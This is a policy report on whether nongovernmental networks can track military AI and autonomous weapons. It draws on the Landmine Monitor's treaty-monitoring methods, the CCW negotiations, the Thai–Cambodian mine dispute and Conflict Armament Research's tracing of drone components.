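# Can nongovernmental monitoring networks track military AI and check compliance with its rules?

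## What is there to monitor, and what counts as monitoring?

In nongovernmental weapons monitoring, researchers outside government collect and publish information on what states and armed groups do with particular arms. The practice took its present shape in the 1990s, when campaigners against landmines began to count casualties and compare governments' conduct with their promises. Other groups have since traced smuggled rifles, studied videos of chemical attacks and searched satellite images for undeclared nuclear sites. The monitors include charities, universities, news organisations and small specialist groups, often linked in international networks. They have no legal right to enter the places they study.

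Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to recognise objects in video, steer drones and rank possible targets. Whether outsiders can track this as they have tracked mines depends partly on what they can observe and partly on which rules governments have accepted. Writers on the subject use several key terms loosely, so this section defines them first.

### A mine on a path

Monitoring means collecting and publishing information, over time, on what states or armed groups do about a weapon or a rule. For example, when a farmer finds an antipersonnel mine on a path, a researcher might photograph it, note the date, place and model, and publish the record with earlier finds from the same district. The record alone does not show wrongdoing, because the mine might be forty years old or the country might never have joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

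Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping a rule. For the mine, the researcher would have to show that the treaty already bound the country when the mine was laid, that the treaty bans that type of mine (it doesn't cover mines that only a vehicle sets off), and that the government's own forces laid it. Showing who used a weapon, rather than only that it was used, is called attribution. Markings on the casing may point to a factory, but armies and rebels lay mines captured from each other, so the model alone rarely identifies the user.

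Inspection is access to sites, equipment or records that the inspected party must allow. An inspector could open an army depot and count the mines against the ledger. A researcher whom the ministry invites to the same depot is not inspecting it, because the ministry may refuse the next request. Governments often reserve the word "verification" for official arrangements that include a right to inspect. Outsiders also judge compliance, but without that right. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the research arm of the campaigns against both weapons, has done so since 1999.

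### Development, deployment and use

An outsider might track the development, deployment or use of military AI, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the others. Development covers everything before armed forces have a working system, including research, contracts, training the software on data, and trials. Deployment begins when a unit receives the system and can operate it. Use means a particular attack in which the system played a part.

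A manufacturer's video of a drone picking out a tank shows at most that the software worked once on a test range. A photograph of the same model with a brigade at the front shows that soldiers have it. A researcher can't tell from either one whether the software or a pilot chose the target in a later strike that killed a family. Mine monitors mostly avoid this problem because a mine works in only one way, so a mine injury proves that someone used a mine.

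Different rules also apply at different stages. A ban on using a weapon does not restrict research on it, and a duty to test a weapon applies before it is fielded. A monitor who reports that a state "has" autonomous weapons therefore has to specify the stage, or readers cannot tell which rules apply.

### Weapons that choose, and software that recommends

In this report, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. Read literally, this definition could include landmines, since a pressure plate is a kind of sensor. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, avoids this problem by excluding mines from its scope.

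No treaty settles what counts as military AI. HLS PILAC's *A Compilation of Materials Apparently Reflective of States' Views* (2020), which a Harvard law programme assembled from UN statements and government websites, noted that no legal instrument applicable to armed conflict defined "autonomous weapon" or "artificial intelligence". In 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, still found no agreed definition in international forums. Writers often confuse the terms as well. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) complains that people treat "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" as the same thing.

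The American categories are useful because they distinguish what the operator does from what the weapon does. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the example of the "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a target that a person picked. An operator-supervised weapon picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon picks its own targets with nobody in a position to intervene.

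One small drone can fall into all of these categories in a week. Suppose a quadcopter has a camera, a radio link, an explosive charge and a cheap onboard computer. On Monday the pilot watches the video and flies it into a truck by hand. On Wednesday the enemy is jamming the radio, so the pilot marks a truck on the screen and the software stays locked on to it for the last few hundred metres after the link drops. On Friday the crew sets a search area and a type of target, "vehicles", and the drone searches, chooses and strikes on its own. The airframe, camera and charge stay the same while the software and the setting change, and a crew can alter either between flights.

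Decision-support systems, by contrast, analyse data such as drone video, intercepted calls or phone locations and recommend targets or actions to people, who formally decide. The weapon then used may be an ordinary bomb from an ordinary aircraft, with nothing to link it to the program. The line between these systems and autonomous weapons is also less firm than the definitions suggest. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the AI-enabled "kill chain", the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets, should itself count as a weapon system. The argument is strong if the software also launches the strike, but if a person still approves each target, it would bring much ordinary military software under weapons rules. A monitor would then need to know how the approval works in practice before calling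 the software a weapon system.

That practical question is called human control, the degree to which people understand, direct and can stop a use of force. States disagree on how much is enough. The US directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants "meaningful human control", and diplomats in Geneva have worked with a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". None of these phrases comes with a measure that an outsider could check, such as a minimum time for a person to review a target.

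### Rules that already exist

The law of armed conflict binds every party to a war, whatever weapons it uses. Attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians. They must call off an attack if they expect civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions, including checking that the target is military. These duties also apply when software chooses or recommends the strike.

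Compliance is hard to monitor because the rules depend largely on what the attackers knew and expected beforehand. A strike that kills civilians may be lawful, and an indiscriminate strike is unlawful even if it hits only soldiers, so a crater and a list of the dead are only a starting point for an inquiry. The law also covers weapons development. Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but not to publish the result. The United States, Israel and India have not joined the Protocol, although the United States conducts such reviews as policy.

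Political commitments are more demanding but less binding. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states, not including Russia or China, had endorsed by the end of 2024. The declaration covers military AI generally, including decision-support software. Endorsing states undertake, among other things, to conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel, test systems across their life cycle and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also undertake to release appropriate information about how they carry this out, but each state decides what is appropriate. The declaration has no legal force and sets up no body to receive reports, so a state that publishes nothing faces no formal consequence.

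National policies can be more detailed, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is the one outsiders cite most. Its current published text, from January 2023, requires realistic testing of weapons with autonomous functions and, with some exceptions, approval by senior officials before an autonomous weapon enters formal development. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Even a general has got this wrong. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the earlier 2012 version, cites General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command. In 2021 he described a human in the decision to kill as the line he drew, "well within our current policies", and the news outlet that reported his remarks called it official policy. No such requirement existed, so a monitor would be wrong to accuse the Pentagon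 of breaking a "human in the loop" rule.

The directive is also an internal order. It binds the department's own staff, no foreign court can enforce it, and a president can have it rewritten. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. No revised text appears to be public, so only the 2023 version is available for comparison, and it may be replaced. Congress may add firmer rules. By July a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include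 safeguards in the annual defence bill.

### The Geneva talks and the vote in New York

States might write a treaty through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN agreement to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. Autonomous weapons have been on its agenda since 2014. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Its most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

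From 2023 a group of governmental experts had the task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations 2025). The group's chair proposed a "rolling text" in 2024, which delegations revised session by session. Wide gaps remained early this year. The *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the meetings, recorded complaints that the draft had lost earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. Of the three, traceability matters most to a monitor because it concerns whether anyone can reconstruct afterwards what a system did and why.

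The mandate ran out in 2026, and two proposals for the next one circulated in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for twenty-five days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

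On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. A year earlier the committee had voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a milder text that asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support therefore grew slightly even though the request was stronger. But such resolutions are recommendations, and this one left open whether the "instrument" should be binding, so the 163 votes do not show how many states want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations campaigning for a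 treaty, put that number at 98 during the November conference. The legal news service Jurist describes the 98 more loosely, as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. The conference left the instrument's legal status undecided, so the group will draft it first and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The group meets in March and August 2027.

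Accounts differ slightly on who blocked the stronger mandate. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s reporting, blames Russia, but Jurist names the United States as well. Washington preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, while Moscow raised procedural objections and held that existing law already governs these weapons. The seven-state group and a majority of the participating governments answered that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

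The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, since the group's task is now to produce an instrument rather than the elements of one. But the group must still decide by consensus, and the instrument's legal force is still an open question. Those were the points in dispute.

Military AI other than weapons has even less of a forum. The Geneva talks concern lethal autonomous weapons, so software that only recommends targets is largely outside their scope. The First Committee has passed resolutions on the wider subject, including one on AI in the military domain in November 2025, which passed by 166 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. That resolution created no obligations, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States and Russia opposed it.

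### Checking without a treaty

Monitors therefore have no treaty text on autonomous weapons to check anyone against, and will have none before 2028. A protocol adopted that year would take effect only after twenty states accepted it, and would bind only the states that had. For now, "violation" is the wrong word for merely possessing or using an autonomous weapon. Monitors can still measure conduct against existing rules, provided each finding names the rule.

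| Stage | Available yardstick | Whom it binds | A question an outsider could pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Article 36 weapons review | Parties to the 1977 Protocol | Does the state have a review procedure, and did it cover this system? |
| Development and deployment | Directive 3000.09 | The US defence department | Did the required officials approve the system, and did realistic tests come first? |
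| All stages | 2023 Political Declaration | Endorsing states, politically only | What has the state published about carrying out its promises? |
| Use | Law of armed conflict | Every party to a conflict | Did the attackers do what was feasible to check the target? |

Monitors can also use states' own statements. If a government has told the UN that it will always keep a person in control of lethal force, a researcher can compare its later contracts, footage and strikes with that statement. The Harvard compilation contains many such statements, but they are unevenly spread, with pages of entries for some states and none for Andorra. Its editors warned that including a statement implied no view on its legal weight. Breaking such a promise is seldom unlawful, but it can be worth documenting because it embarrasses the government.

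Without an agreed definition of autonomous weapons, a monitor can adopt its own, publish it and apply it to every country alike. But if states later settle on a different definition, years of records may no longer match the rule. It is safer to record facts such as which sensors a weapon carries, which modes its maker advertises, and who could stop it and at what point. The label "autonomous" can then go in a separate column, which researchers can revise once states negotiating in Geneva agree on a text.

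## How does the Landmine Monitor check a treaty that has no inspectors?

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty gives monitors a definition and a flat prohibition, which they lack for autonomous weapons. An antipersonnel mine is one that explodes from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. States that join promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines, to destroy their stocks within four years and to clear their mined land within ten. But the treaty set up no inspectorate. Governments report on themselves every year, and a government that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General. The campaigners who lobbied for the treaty do most of the checking.

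### From campaign to monitor

Six organisations that had seen what mines did to the communities where they worked founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992. They included Human Rights Watch, the Mines Advisory Group and the French charity Handicap International. The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997, the year the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, shared the Nobel Peace Prize. In June 1998, nine months before the treaty took effect, the campaign created Landmine Monitor to track what governments did about it. According to the campaign's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), NGOs had never before jointly monitored a disarmament treaty in a systematic and sustained way. The first annual report appeared in 1999. The project added cluster munitions in 2008 and became the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor in 2010.

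The preface to the 2025 edition describes the Monitor as "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime" but an attempt by civil society to hold governments to their obligations. The Monitor works mainly from public information and makes some field visits, but does not put its researchers in danger. The same preface also calls it the "de facto monitoring regime" for the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and an example of "civil society-based verification". Both descriptions are fair, because the Monitor does judge compliance, but only from what governments, soldiers, journalists and local people have disclosed.

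The network has shrunk. In the early 2000s, more than a hundred researchers in about ninety countries contributed. The 2025 edition had a central editorial team of twelve and more than a dozen researchers, who covered more than thirty countries with help from local campaigners. Some of the loss matters less than it would have in 1999, because editors can now read what soldiers at the front post on Telegram. But casualty figures depend on work that editors can't do from their desks, such as visiting a district hospital to ask how many amputees came in last month.

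### One annual cycle

The Landmine Monitor's 2025 edition covers calendar year 2024, plus later events up to October 2025 where the editors could include them. From January to October 2025, the team did research, updated its country profiles and drafted the global chapters on policy, casualties, clearance and funding. Its footnotes cite ministry press releases, UN notices of treaty actions, newspaper reports, interviews with ambassadors, Telegram and X posts, and notes that campaigners took at diplomatic meetings.

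Much of the Monitor's routine material comes from governments themselves. Article 7 of the treaty requires each member to send the UN Secretary-General a transparency report within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and then by 30 April every year. The state must declare its stockpile by type and quantity, the mines it keeps for training, the places it knows or suspects to be mined, its progress in destroying stocks and closing factories, and what it has done to warn civilians. Not every member files, and in March 2025 the treaty's committee on compliance wrote to all 164 members to remind them of the duty (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2025). Tuvalu has yet to send its first report. Laos, which has not joined the treaty, last filed a voluntary report in 2011 and has promised another.

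The Monitor uses these declarations in two ways. The simpler one is to compare them with the treaty's deadlines. Greece had to destroy its stockpile by 1 March 2008 and Ukraine by 1 June 2010. Both still hold mines, so the Monitor lists both as in violation. It didn't need access to their depots to find this, because both governments admit they have the stocks.

Old declarations also help researchers work out who laid a mine. Ukraine destroyed its PMN-2 mines, a Soviet plastic-cased type, in 2003, and it never held the newer Russian PMN-4. A PMN-4 found in a Ukrainian field is therefore strong evidence that Russian forces laid it. Ukraine's latest report declared nearly 3.4 million mines still in stock, which the Monitor cites as evidence that Ukrainian forces have mines to use.

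This system is weak because nobody checks the declared number of mines against what is in the depot. A state that hid a stockpile and filed plausible reports would look compliant until someone photographed the mines. Missing reports are also hard to interpret. The Monitor names nine states with clearance deadlines, including Chad, Nigeria and Sudan, that in 2024 either released no land or did not report on it, and a reader cannot tell which was true of each state.

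Casualty counting follows the same cycle, and the totals grow as it goes on. In June 2026, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 people killed or injured in Myanmar during 2025. The full report, published on 24 November, listed 1,891. The Syrian figure was 1,602 in both. The June table was openly unfinished, but the increase for Myanmar shows how much a national count depends on which sources have come in. Even the final totals are minimums for the same reason.

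The Monitor recorded 6,279 casualties of mines and other leftover explosives in 2024: 1,945 killed, 4,325 injured and nine whose fate it could not establish. For 2025 it recorded at least 6,929, the most since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report, gives at least 1,955 killed and 4,930 injured. Nearly all of the rise came from Syria, where casualties increased by 587 as people returned to mined land after the fall of the Assad government. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Myanmar had the most casualties of any country for the third year running. Its total was down from 2,029 in 2024.

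A Monitoring and Research Committee of five NGOs reviews the draft chapters, together with the editorial team leaders and campaign staff. In 2025 the five were the Colombian Campaign to Ban Landmines, DanChurchAid, Human Rights Watch, Humanity & Inclusion (formerly Handicap International) and Mines Action Canada. The reviewers are experts, but they are hardly independent, since all five NGOs want the ban to succeed. Mark Hiznay, who represented Human Rights Watch on the committee, was also on the team that wrote the chapter on mine use, which relies in several places on Human Rights Watch's own investigations.

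Governments also help check the Monitor's work. It asks them, and anyone else, for "comments, clarifications, and corrections", and treats its work as something to update continually. A defence ministry can therefore challenge an entry, but it then has to supply a fact to replace the one it disputes. The timing of publication adds some pressure. The 2025 edition came out in Geneva on 1 December, the day the treaty's members opened their annual meeting there, so the findings were new when diplomats met.

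### Degrees of certainty

The Monitor's editors choose their verbs with some care when they write about who has used mines. In the 2025 edition the main cases ran like this:

| Accused | The Monitor's wording | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, in Ukraine since 2022 | Has used mines "extensively" | At least 13 types found, some that Ukraine never held; posts by Russian soldiers; drone footage from Kherson |
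| Iran and North Korea, on their borders | "Reports indicated" use | News reports and, for North Korea, the South Korean authorities |
| Ukraine, around Izium in 2022 | "Credible information" of use | Witness interviews, rocket remains, a UN commission's finding |
| Ukraine, 2024–2025 | "Increasing indications", scale "unclear" | Videos and interviews with soldiers from both sides, at places the Monitor could not confirm |
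| Cambodia, July 2025 onwards | Thailand "alleged"; Cambodia "denied" | Mines that Thai forces recovered, and an outside expert's view of them |

The finding on Russia rests on several independent kinds of evidence. The mine types narrow down who used them, soldiers filmed themselves laying mines from drones, and people in Kherson described their injuries to researchers. The editors are confident that Russia used mines on a large scale, but they say they cannot systematically survey and attribute all mine use in Ukraine while fighting keeps people out of the worst areas.

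The evidence about Ukraine's conduct in 2024 and 2025 is thinner. In one video, a Ukrainian soldier explains a home-made mine that throws out four tripwires after a drone drops it. In another, a Russian soldier shows a mine that he attributes to the Ukrainians. The word "indications" seems about right for this evidence, because the first soldier had reason to boast, the second had reason to lie, and the Monitor could not establish where the mines fell.

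Izium is a harder case to judge. Russia controlled the city for about five months in 2022. After Ukrainian troops retook it, Human Rights Watch researchers interviewed more than a hundred people in the district and concluded that Ukrainian forces had fired rockets carrying small PFM mines into areas around Russian positions, causing at least eleven civilian casualties. Rockets of that type carry nothing else. A photograph of one spent warhead showed the Ukrainian word for "from" handwritten on its side, followed by the name of an organisation in Kyiv. In 2023, a UN commission of inquiry found that Ukrainian forces had "likely" carried out such attacks. The Monitor's phrase "credible information" seems weak for this much evidence, and a reader might wonder whether it would have been as cautious about a less sympathetic government. But the Monitor has been blunt about Ukraine's stockpile and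 legal position.

The wording is more a drafting habit than a fixed scale, and it is inconsistent. The summary at the front of the 2025 edition cites "increasing indications" of mine use by Ukraine, but the chapter on use opens by listing Ukraine with Russia and Myanmar among the states where the Monitor "identified new use".

Some mines are harder to check because their legality depends on how a soldier sets them up. The Russian MON-50 throws steel fragments in one direction. The treaty does not forbid it if a soldier watching the road fires it by hand, but it becomes a banned antipersonnel mine if the soldier fits a tripwire. A researcher cannot tell from the casing alone how the mine was set up and needs a picture of the fuze. Among mines, the MON-50 is the closest parallel to a drone that a crew can switch between piloted and autonomous flight. However, a photograph can show a tripwire,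 while it would not show the drone's flight mode.

### The Thai–Cambodian border

The Monitor's most awkward recent case arose in July 2025 between two treaty members, one of which had hosted the treaty's five-yearly review conference eight months earlier.

On 16 July a mine injured three Thai soldiers on patrol near Chong Bok, on the border with Cambodia. Thailand said its investigators had found that the mines there were recently laid PMN-2s, a type Thailand neither used nor stocked. On 23 July a soldier lost a leg in another blast, which injured four others. Four days of fighting followed, until a ceasefire on 28 July. On 4 August Thai troops searched a position that Cambodian soldiers had occupied and reported finding eighteen antipersonnel mines, two in the ground and sixteen in a sack. Three more blasts injured Thai soldiers that month, and in September Thailand reported finding four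 more PMN-2s on a patrol route.

Cambodia denied laying any of the mines. It said they were old and on Cambodian soil, and that nobody credible and independent had investigated. The mines could be old, because civil war left that border among the most heavily mined places in the world, as Cambodia (2026) noted again in its latest Article 7 report. The worst contamination follows the K5 belt, a barrier of minefields from the 1980s. Thailand replied that it had already cleared the area. According to the news site Prachatai English, the Thai army said it had surveyed the site of the first blast and handed it over as safe.

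The two sides disputed both where the mines lay and how old they were, but only their age matters under the Mine Ban Treaty. Members promise never to use antipersonnel mines under any circumstances, including on their own territory. Cambodia broke the treaty if its soldiers laid the mines in July 2025 on either side of the border, but not if the mines dated from the 1980s.

There is some outside evidence on that question. A British-based mine expert who had worked in Cambodia looked at images from the Thai military and Reuters, and judged that the PMN-2s had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia had suggested that floods and erosion might make an old mine look new. The expert rejected this, saying floodwater could not clean mines "and then bury them tidily again". This is good evidence of the mines' age, and Reuters's own pictures make it less dependent on the Thai army. It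 does not show who laid them. The best evidence on that point is the sack of mines in the Cambodian position, but the source for the sack is the Thai army.

Thailand then turned to the treaty's own dispute procedure. Under Article 8, a member can send another a request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the other has 28 days to answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first member can take the complaint to a meeting of all the members, which can vote by simple majority to send a fact-finding mission of up to nine experts. The accused state must admit the mission on at least 72 hours' notice and let it work for up to fourteen days. An accused state can also invite a mission without a vote. The treaty therefore allows inspections, but only if governments choose to use this procedure, and none had, as Thailand (2025) told the members' meeting that December.

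Thailand first wrote to the Secretary-General on 24 July 2025, as the fighting began. It sent more detail on 22 August, briefed forty diplomats in Geneva and gave the ICBL a copy of its submission to the treaty's compliance committee. Cambodia's reply reached Thailand in October. Thailand complained that the reply did not address the specific incidents, according to Nation Thailand's *Sihasak slams Cambodia, saying its explanations are unacceptable over newly planted landmines*.

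On 5 December Thailand's foreign minister, Phuangketkeow (2025), told the members in Geneva that seven Thai soldiers had by then lost legs. He said that observers from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, had confirmed that the mines were fresh, and that Thailand had video of Cambodian personnel training with PMN-2s. The ASEAN finding would be the most useful evidence, since neither government employed the observers, but here it was reported by Thailand, one of the parties. He did not ask for a vote, but asked the Secretary-General to use his "good offices" to help set up an independent mission. He also asked what would happen after the next casualty if a State Party "can plant new mines and simply deny it without consequence". At the same meeting, the members unanimously gave Cambodia until the end of 2030 to finish clearing its old minefields, according to AKP's *Cambodia's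 Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025).

Fighting broke out again that month, and the two countries signed a new ceasefire on 27 December. In February 2026 the Thai navy reported six more PMN-2s, which it called recently laid. Cambodia's mine authority replied that findings by Thailand alone "cannot be considered definitive" and that the matter needed joint technical verification, according to Nika (2026), in *Cambodia Reaffirms Ottawa Convention Commitments Amid Reports of Anti-Personnel Mines Along Border*. Both governments have said they want a neutral or joint investigation, but no mission appears to have gone. The ceasefire was still holding in August, when RANE's *Thailand and Cambodia Maintain an Uneasy Ceasefire* (2026) reported that a thirteenth Thai soldier had lost a limb since the conflict began. He had stepped on a mine during a survey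 in late July, and this time the Thai army called it an accident.

The Monitor's 2025 edition sets out the incidents by date, the type of mine, the expert's reading, Cambodia's denial and each step under Article 8. This is useful because it gives diplomats from uninvolved countries one account that neither ministry wrote. But the editors left the charge as an allegation, and on their evidence they could hardly have done more. They had no access to the craters, and one party's army had handled almost every mine in the case before anyone else saw it. Over years of visits, a researcher might find villagers or former soldiers who know who laid the mines, but the Monitor's rule against going into danger keeps researchers away during the weeks when the traces are fresh. A mission with a right of entry could examine the ground, take its own samples and question soldiers on both sides, so the missing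 vote matters more here than any shortage of researchers.

### What exposure does to governments

Mary Wareham coordinated the Monitor in its early years and still leads its research on ban policy. In a 2008 book chapter she called the method "evidence-based advocacy". Campaigners gather facts, present them to a government and its peers, and count on the government to care what its peers think. Wareham helped build the Monitor, so her view of its influence is an insider's. It can be tested against what governments did after the Monitor or its member groups named them.

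Human Rights Watch published its findings on Izium on 31 January 2023, and Ukraine said the same day that its competent authorities would study them. That June it promised an inquiry. It told treaty meetings in June 2024 and June 2025 that it was still investigating, while signs of new Ukrainian mine use multiplied. The report drew a quick answer and a public commitment, but the inquiry had not produced a result.

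That a Thai ministry sent its evidence to the campaign suggests that governments value the Monitor's opinion. Elsewhere the Monitor's effect is slow or absent. Greece began shipping its overdue mines to Croatia for destruction only in 2024, sixteen years late, and the shipments stopped the next year. Myanmar never joined the treaty, and its army has laid mines every year since the Monitor's first report in 1999. However, 94 members have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. Nobody can say how much of that is due to the Monitor, because those states also had a legal duty to destroy their mines, and most had decided to give them up before anyone began to check.

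Events in 2025 tested the theory in a different way. On 18 March the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia, and Finland followed on 1 April. The Monitor had evidence that could embarrass them. Latvia's armed forces had assessed withdrawal in January 2024 and advised against it, and their commander had said that far more efficient weapons existed. Estonia's commander had told a parliamentary committee as recently as December 2024 that there was no current need to withdraw. The Finnish forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. All five countries had voted every year for the UN resolution that supports the treaty.

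The five withdrawals went ahead despite objections from the UN Secretary-General, the president of the ICRC and at least 22 member states, a statement by 101 Nobel laureates and a petition signed by more than 80,000 people. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland had said they would then start making mines. Lebanon has joined, and the treaty now has 162 members, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), down from 166 a year before.

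This kind of monitoring compares what a government has promised with what it does, and a government that is cheating has something to lose when a researcher finds a difference. Rather than cheat, these five governments announced what they meant to do, gave reasons that their voters largely accepted, and withdrew from the treaty. The Monitor can still record a Polish mine, but the treaty has not bound Poland since February. The problem is worse for military AI, since a government can drop a political declaration or a national policy without even the six months' notice that the Mine Ban Treaty requires.

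Ukraine could not leave the treaty during its war with Russia, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. On 18 July 2025 it instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty for as long as the war lasts. The treaty has no provision for suspension. Ukraine's bill cited a general rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. Ukraine argued that it had signed the ban relying on Russia's 1994 promise not to attack it.

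The Monitor's editors call the suspension unlawful. Their main argument is strong. The treaty bans mines under any circumstances, allows no reservations and was plainly written with wars in mind, so a war cannot be the unforeseen event that cancels it. They add that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out such a plea during armed conflict, but this overstates the article, which only leaves open the questions that hostilities raise about treaties.

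Any other member could have sent Kyiv a request for clarification under Article 8, about Izium since 2023 or about the suspension since July 2025. According to Thailand's account of how the procedure has been used, none did. The Monitor's editors describe the other members' public reaction to the setbacks of 2025 as "relatively muted".

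## How do investigators identify a weapon and trace its source from outside?

The Landmine Monitor reported Thailand's charge against Cambodia only as an allegation, partly because its editors never saw the mines in the ground. Some investigators get closer to the weapon by taking wreckage apart and tracing its components, matching photographs of remnants to known types, or studying the area in satellite images. They have no right of entry either, so they depend on whoever holds the wreckage or footage or operates the satellite.

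### Following a component back to its seller

Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that began work in 2011, photographs weapons where fighters used or lost them and asks manufacturers where the parts went. CAR's *A Case For Tracing* puts the total at more than 600,000 weapons, munitions and related items in 28 conflict areas.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) has worked with the national authorities in Ukraine since 2018. When a drone or missile comes down, investigators open the remains and photograph the circuit boards and chips. They record makers' marks, part numbers, and batch and date codes, and store them with the date and location. They occasionally use pictures from social media but do not base an investigation on them because, according to CAR's *Field Work*, their origin is often hard to verify.

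CAR then chooses which components to trace, because tracing every chip would overburden the manufacturers and some chips carry no useful mark. It sends the manufacturer a trace request with the markings, photographs and circumstances of the find, and the manufacturer has 28 days to answer, according to a Washington Tariff & Trade Letter report on a CAR briefing. If the company can match the batch to a sale, it names the buyer. CAR writes to the buyer, then to the buyer's customer, and so on until a record is missing or someone declines to answer.

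*Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (CAR and David Hayes, 2025) describes how investigators linked drones used in two wars. In 2023 they found a Japanese-made component in the wreck of a Shahed 136, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia crashes into Ukrainian targets. The manufacturer confirmed that it was the same model UN experts had found in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The components came from one production batch, which had gone in 2017 to a Hong Kong company, with a Chinese electronics firm named as the end user. The Hong Kong company was not under sanctions then but is now.

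CAR investigators examined nearly 2,000 components from twenty Shahed-type drones that Ukraine recovered between 2022 and 2024. They could identify the brand on more than 1,400. All but 15 of those carried the brands of companies based in 13 countries other than Russia and Iran. The brand doesn't show where a part was made, because many chip companies design their products but pay factories elsewhere to make them. Some of the parts were also counterfeit. CAR found no evidence that the brand owners had sold parts to Iran, or to Russia since the 2022 invasion, or had known how their products would be used.

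Date codes can be as useful as brands. A Shahed recovered on 22 April 2023 contained a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made between 9 and 15 January. Someone had bought the part, built it into a drone and got the drone to the front in less than fifteen weeks, so Iran was still obtaining new parts. Three months later CAR compared two newly recovered drones with earlier ones and concluded from their design and components that Russia had begun building its own version, the Geran-2.

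In the Middle East, the origin of the components alone would have misled investigators about who supplied the weapons. CAR documented more than 800 missile and drone components seized on their way to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Only 5 per cent came from Iran, and the rest came from 16 other countries and territories (AlTaher, 2026, *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran*). CAR linked the shipments to Iran through other evidence, including labels that gave the missiles their Iranian names instead of the Houthi ones. Yemeni forces fighting the Houthis made the seizures and had an interest in blaming Iran. However, they could hardly have faked the date codes showing that some electronics were less than two years old, and manufacturers can check those codes.

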